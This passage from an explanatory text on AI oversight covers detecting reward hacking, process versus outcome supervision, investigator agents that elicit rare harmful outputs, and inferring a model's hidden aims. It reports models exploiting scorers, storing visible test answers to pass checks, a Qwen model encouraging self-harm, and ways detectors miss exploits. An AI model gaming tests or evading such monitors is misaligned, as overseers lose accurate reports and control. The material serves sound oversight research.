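The compressed representation also gives the overseer a second signal. Miao and colleagues record where the starting policy's answers lie in T, then measure how far each new answer t lies from them with the Mahalanobis distance:

D(t) = √((t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ))

Here μ is the average position of the starting answers and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose T has two uncorrelated dimensions, and the starting answers have standard deviations of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An answer 2 away from the average in the first dimension has a distance of 2. An answer only 0.5 away in the second has a distance of 5, because the starting answers vary much less in that dimension.

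If the starting answers are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, and the overseer can flag any answer so distant that fewer than 1 in 100 starting answers would be as far away. With two dimensions, the threshold is a distance of about 3. Miao and colleagues call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. Like the self-internalization gap, it can help a developer decide when to stop training.

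Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that exploited the scorer lay much further out than normal ones. Ordinary reward models didn't show this pattern. Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of D from the reward during training. On harmlessness with Qwen2.5-7B, this turned a loss to the ordinary model with a KL penalty into a modest lead, 34% to 27%. On helpfulness prompts, the gain over InfoRM alone was small, with 32% wins and 28% losses.

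### Does compression hide new faults?

The bottleneck keeps a feature only if it helps predict the raters' choices, so it can discard something important that the raters missed. In the earlier example, raters skimmed two programs and missed the security hole in one of them. Encoding the hole adds a penalty of 2.3β without improving the predictions, so training pushes the representation to place both programs at the same point. If they coincide, they get the same score and the same distance, and an outlier detector can't flag the difference.

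Miao and colleagues' evidence doesn't show how often this happens. They used GPT-4 to label the exploiting answers according to common patterns of reward hacking such as redundancy and excessive caution, so the detector's success shows that it recognises known kinds of exploit. Compression is also incomplete in practice, and a feature that raters overlook may survive because it tends to occur with one they notice. A direct test would plant a fault that the raters can't see, train the policy to produce it, and check whether the distance rises.

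The detector can also miss exploits that the starting policy already produces. If 1% of the starting answers exploit the scorer and training raises that share to 50%, the new answers may be no farther from the starting policy than before. A policy that learns to write unusually good answers also moves away from its starting point, so a large distance is a reason to read the answer but doesn't prove a fault.

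An overseer can avoid part of this loss by using the compressed model for the reward and a separate, uncompressed model for detection. A detector that isn't trained on the preference labels won't learn from them to discard information the raters missed.

### Scoring the steps as well as the result

A model can reach a correct answer through sound reasoning or a shortcut, and a score for the answer alone doesn't show which it used. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to state when training on results will favour the shortcut. They split the useful part of a problem into C, the logic needed to solve it, and S, a surface feature that happens to predict the answer in the training data. They assume that S is much easier to learn than C, and that once S is known, C adds no information about the reward R.

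Under these assumptions a model can earn nearly the full reward with a representation Z that depends on S alone. Such a representation satisfies

I(Z; C | S) = 0

so it holds no information about the logic beyond what the shortcut already gives. This follows at once, because a function of S can't add anything to S. The harder claim is that training will choose this representation over one that also includes C, and for that Chen and colleagues rely on the assumption that training prefers features that are easier to learn.

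They also derive a floor on the error for new kinds of problem. If the shortcut works on a share η of problem types, and the average loss is at least δ on the others, then

risk ≥ (1 − η) · δ

With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the risk is at least 0.1. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so a million more examples of the same types wouldn't lower this bound. The bound assumes that the shortcut earns the full reward, so it would no longer apply if training included examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

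Process supervision scores each step. Chen and colleagues prove that if a shortcut can't produce valid steps, a policy with the best possible step scores can't be using it. The proof assumes a step scorer that recognises invalid steps, and they acknowledge that such scorers are expensive and hard to build where the correct steps are unclear. They add, without a full proof, that an imperfect scorer is enough as long as its shortcuts don't coincide with the policy's. The same requirement limits ensembles.

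The experiment used 472 problems from MATH, a standard test of mathematical problem solving, and a version of each with a changed rule. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Policy | Scored on | Normal rules | Changed rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Results | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 points |
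| Qwen2.5-3B | Steps | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Results | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Steps | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Results | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Steps | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 points |

On normal problems, the two kinds of training differ by at most 2 points, so an overseer with only those scores would think them nearly equivalent. On problems with changed rules, the gap is 15 to 30 points. Some policies trained on results restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one.

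The experiment doesn't show that training on results caused the weakness. The shortcut is to use the ordinary order of operations, which the models learned in pretraining, and the comparison doesn't include their scores before either kind of training. Training on step scores may have corrected an existing habit that training on results left unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the logic inside the models by training linear classifiers on their internal activity. With result scores, the classifiers could hardly detect which operation a redefined symbol stood for, but with step scores, detection improved in the deeper layers. Each model had only one run. A linear classifier can also miss information that a model stores in another form, as the parity example showed, so the accuracy figures are stronger evidence.

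A policy can also learn to exploit step scores. The changed-rule test adds a different kind of evidence, because it gives the policy a case where the shortcut and the logic lead to different answers.

### Searching for rare behaviour

An overseer who samples 1,000 outputs will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. The overseer can instead train a second model to find prompts that bring the behaviour out. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) did this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, training models to propose prompts for a given target behaviour. They reported a 100% success rate on a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, and prompts that led to false statements 85% of the time.

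Transluce, a non-profit research lab, extended the idea to behaviours described in ordinary language, such as encouraging self-harm. Reinforcement learning works badly here because nearly every prompt gets zero reward at first, which gives the investigator nothing to learn from. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the lab instead samples responses from a separate proposal model and calculates a lower bound on how strongly the target model tends to behave in the specified way. Transluce calls this the propensity bound, or PRBO.

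The entropy inequality behind the limit σ√(2K) also shows how a proposal model can provide such a bound. Let π be the target policy's distribution of responses to a prompt, q the proposal model's distribution, and s a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how well a response fits the description. Setting f = ln s in the inequality gives

ln E_π[s] ≥ E_q[ln s] − D(q ‖ π)

If every response from the proposal model gets a score of 1, the target policy's average score is at least e^(−D(q ‖ π)).

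Suppose a policy gives harmful advice in 1 of 10,000 responses to some prompt. A hundred samples will contain no example 99% of the time. If a proposal model always gives harmful advice and is 10 nats from the policy, the policy's rate must be at least 1 in 22,000. On a second prompt, the nearest proposal might be 14 nats away, which gives a bound of 1 in 1.2 million. Plain sampling would probably find no harmful advice on either prompt, but the investigator can use the bounds to tell which prompt is closer to causing it.

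According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page where Transluce presents its work, the agents searched Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found previously unknown problems. In one of Schwettmann's examples, an agent played an anxious and depressed user, and a Qwen model encouraged the user to self-harm. An overseer can check an example like this by reading it, which is a large advantage over an average score.

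### What a lower bound on propensity shows

A lower bound shows the minimum rate at which a behaviour occurs on a given prompt. A low bound doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because the search may have missed the best proposal. The bound depends partly on the quality of the search, which makes comparisons between models risky. *BLOOM-WILT*, a stronger search method, beat an earlier automated auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and overturned the earlier method's safety ranking of the models. For self-harm encouragement by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for the behaviour's presence rose from 51% to 100% with no change to the policy.

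The bound also depends on the judge. If the judge gives full marks to harmless responses that make up 1% of the policy's output, a proposal model that imitates them yields a bound of 1%, even though none of them is harmful. Training the investigator against the judge's scores rewards it for finding these errors. Reading the responses catches them, at least where the reader can recognise the behaviour.

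The bound also doesn't cover how often people write such prompts, as Schwettmann acknowledges. Suppose a behaviour occurs in at least 1% of responses to a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million conversations. The overall rate is then at least 1 in 100 million, or at least ten cases a day for a system with a billion daily conversations. The search provides the 1%, but the one in a million has to come from real or simulated user data. Rahn, Qi and colleagues' *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026) narrows this gap by searching for whole categories of realistic queries instead of single prompts that no user is likely to write.

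Some methods estimate the probability of a rare event. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is common, then reweights them to match the original distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth in each of two rounds and 30 of the last 100 prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

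Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. But the estimate holds only for the prompt distribution they specified. They built that distribution by picking random points in another language model's internal map of words and taking the nearest words, and the results changed when they used a different model's map. They describe the figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of behaviour in deployment.

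*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a behaviour, and uses the largest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over the much larger number of queries in deployment. The forecast can fail if users start to write different queries.

### Inferring what the policy is aiming at

A search needs a description of the behaviour to look for. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For a language model, the simplest version assumes that training has found the best balance between reward and staying close to the starting policy π_ref. The reward then follows from the policy's probabilities:

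r(x, y) = τ ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + b(x)

The inferred reward is the implicit reward from direct preference optimisation plus b(x), an unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equal probability, and the trained policy gives A 88% and B 12%. The inferred reward is then about 2τ higher for A than for B. If τ is unknown, so is the size of the gap, just as raters' choices reveal only the product of their attention and the difference in quality.

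Much of the work that applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models uses it for training. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extract rewards from example texts and optimise whole sequences against those rewards. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that ordinary training on examples amounts to a form of inverse reinforcement learning under standard assumptions, and recovers a reward for every token from the trained model.

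*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) comes closer to oversight. It treats the outputs of a model trained with RLHF as an expert's demonstrations, and searches for the reward function that separates them from other outputs by the widest margin. The recovered rewards agreed closely with human judgements. That is encouraging, but RLHF was meant to instil those judgements, so we'd also expect close agreement if the method found the intended aim and missed a small unintended one.

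### Why behaviour doesn't determine an aim

Different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which differences between reward functions each kind of data leaves unresolved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the total for any complete attempt.

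Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps. Reward function 1 gives a point only for a correct final answer. Reward function 2 gives 0.5 immediately for a promising first step, then takes it away if the model later goes wrong.

| Attempt | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good start, correct answer | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (total 1) |
| Good start, then a mistake that ends the attempt | 0, 0 (total 0) | 0.5, −0.5 (total 0) |
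| Good start, cut off after one step | 0 (total 0) | 0.5 (total 0.5) |

If every attempt runs to its end, no amount of data on the model's behaviour can distinguish the two rewards. They lead to different behaviour if the model moves to a setting where someone may stop it after the first step. A recovered reward can therefore explain all the recorded behaviour and still give wrong predictions about a new setting, which is where an overseer most wants to use it.

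When the tests are complete, the aims "solve the task" and "pass the tests" lead to the same behaviour. A reward function fitted to Beigi and colleagues' policy while it trained on complete tests would therefore have looked much like an honest aim, yet the policy soon resumed hacking under the flawed tests.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, add a deeper difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume how well the agent pursues its aims, and with a different assumption, the same behaviour supports a different aim. Take an assistant that stores the answers to the visible tests:

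| Assumed aim | Assumed competence | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | High | Stores the answers |
| Solve the task | Low, because it can't write a general program | Stores the answers |
| Fail the task and the tests | Perverse, because it always picks the worst way to reach its aim | Stores the answers |
| None | Fixed habit | Stores the answers |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some absurd pairs of aim and competence are about as simple as the sensible ones. For example, reversing both the aim and the way the agent pursues it gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

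The overseer needs evidence about competence from another source. Late in training, for example, Beigi and colleagues' policy usually described known hacks as failures, which counts against its having mistaken them for real solutions. Similarly, an assistant that writes general programs whenever there are no visible tests clearly has the skill to write them. Neither observation proves what the model was aiming for, but each makes some of the explanations in the table much less plausible.

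An overseer can also investigate a model instead of fitting a reward function to it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested language-model agents on an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, who had trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models favour. Under realistic conditions, a single agent identified the aim in only 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it settled on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers knew there was a hidden aim and could check the answer, but an overseer of a deployed model usually has neither advantage.
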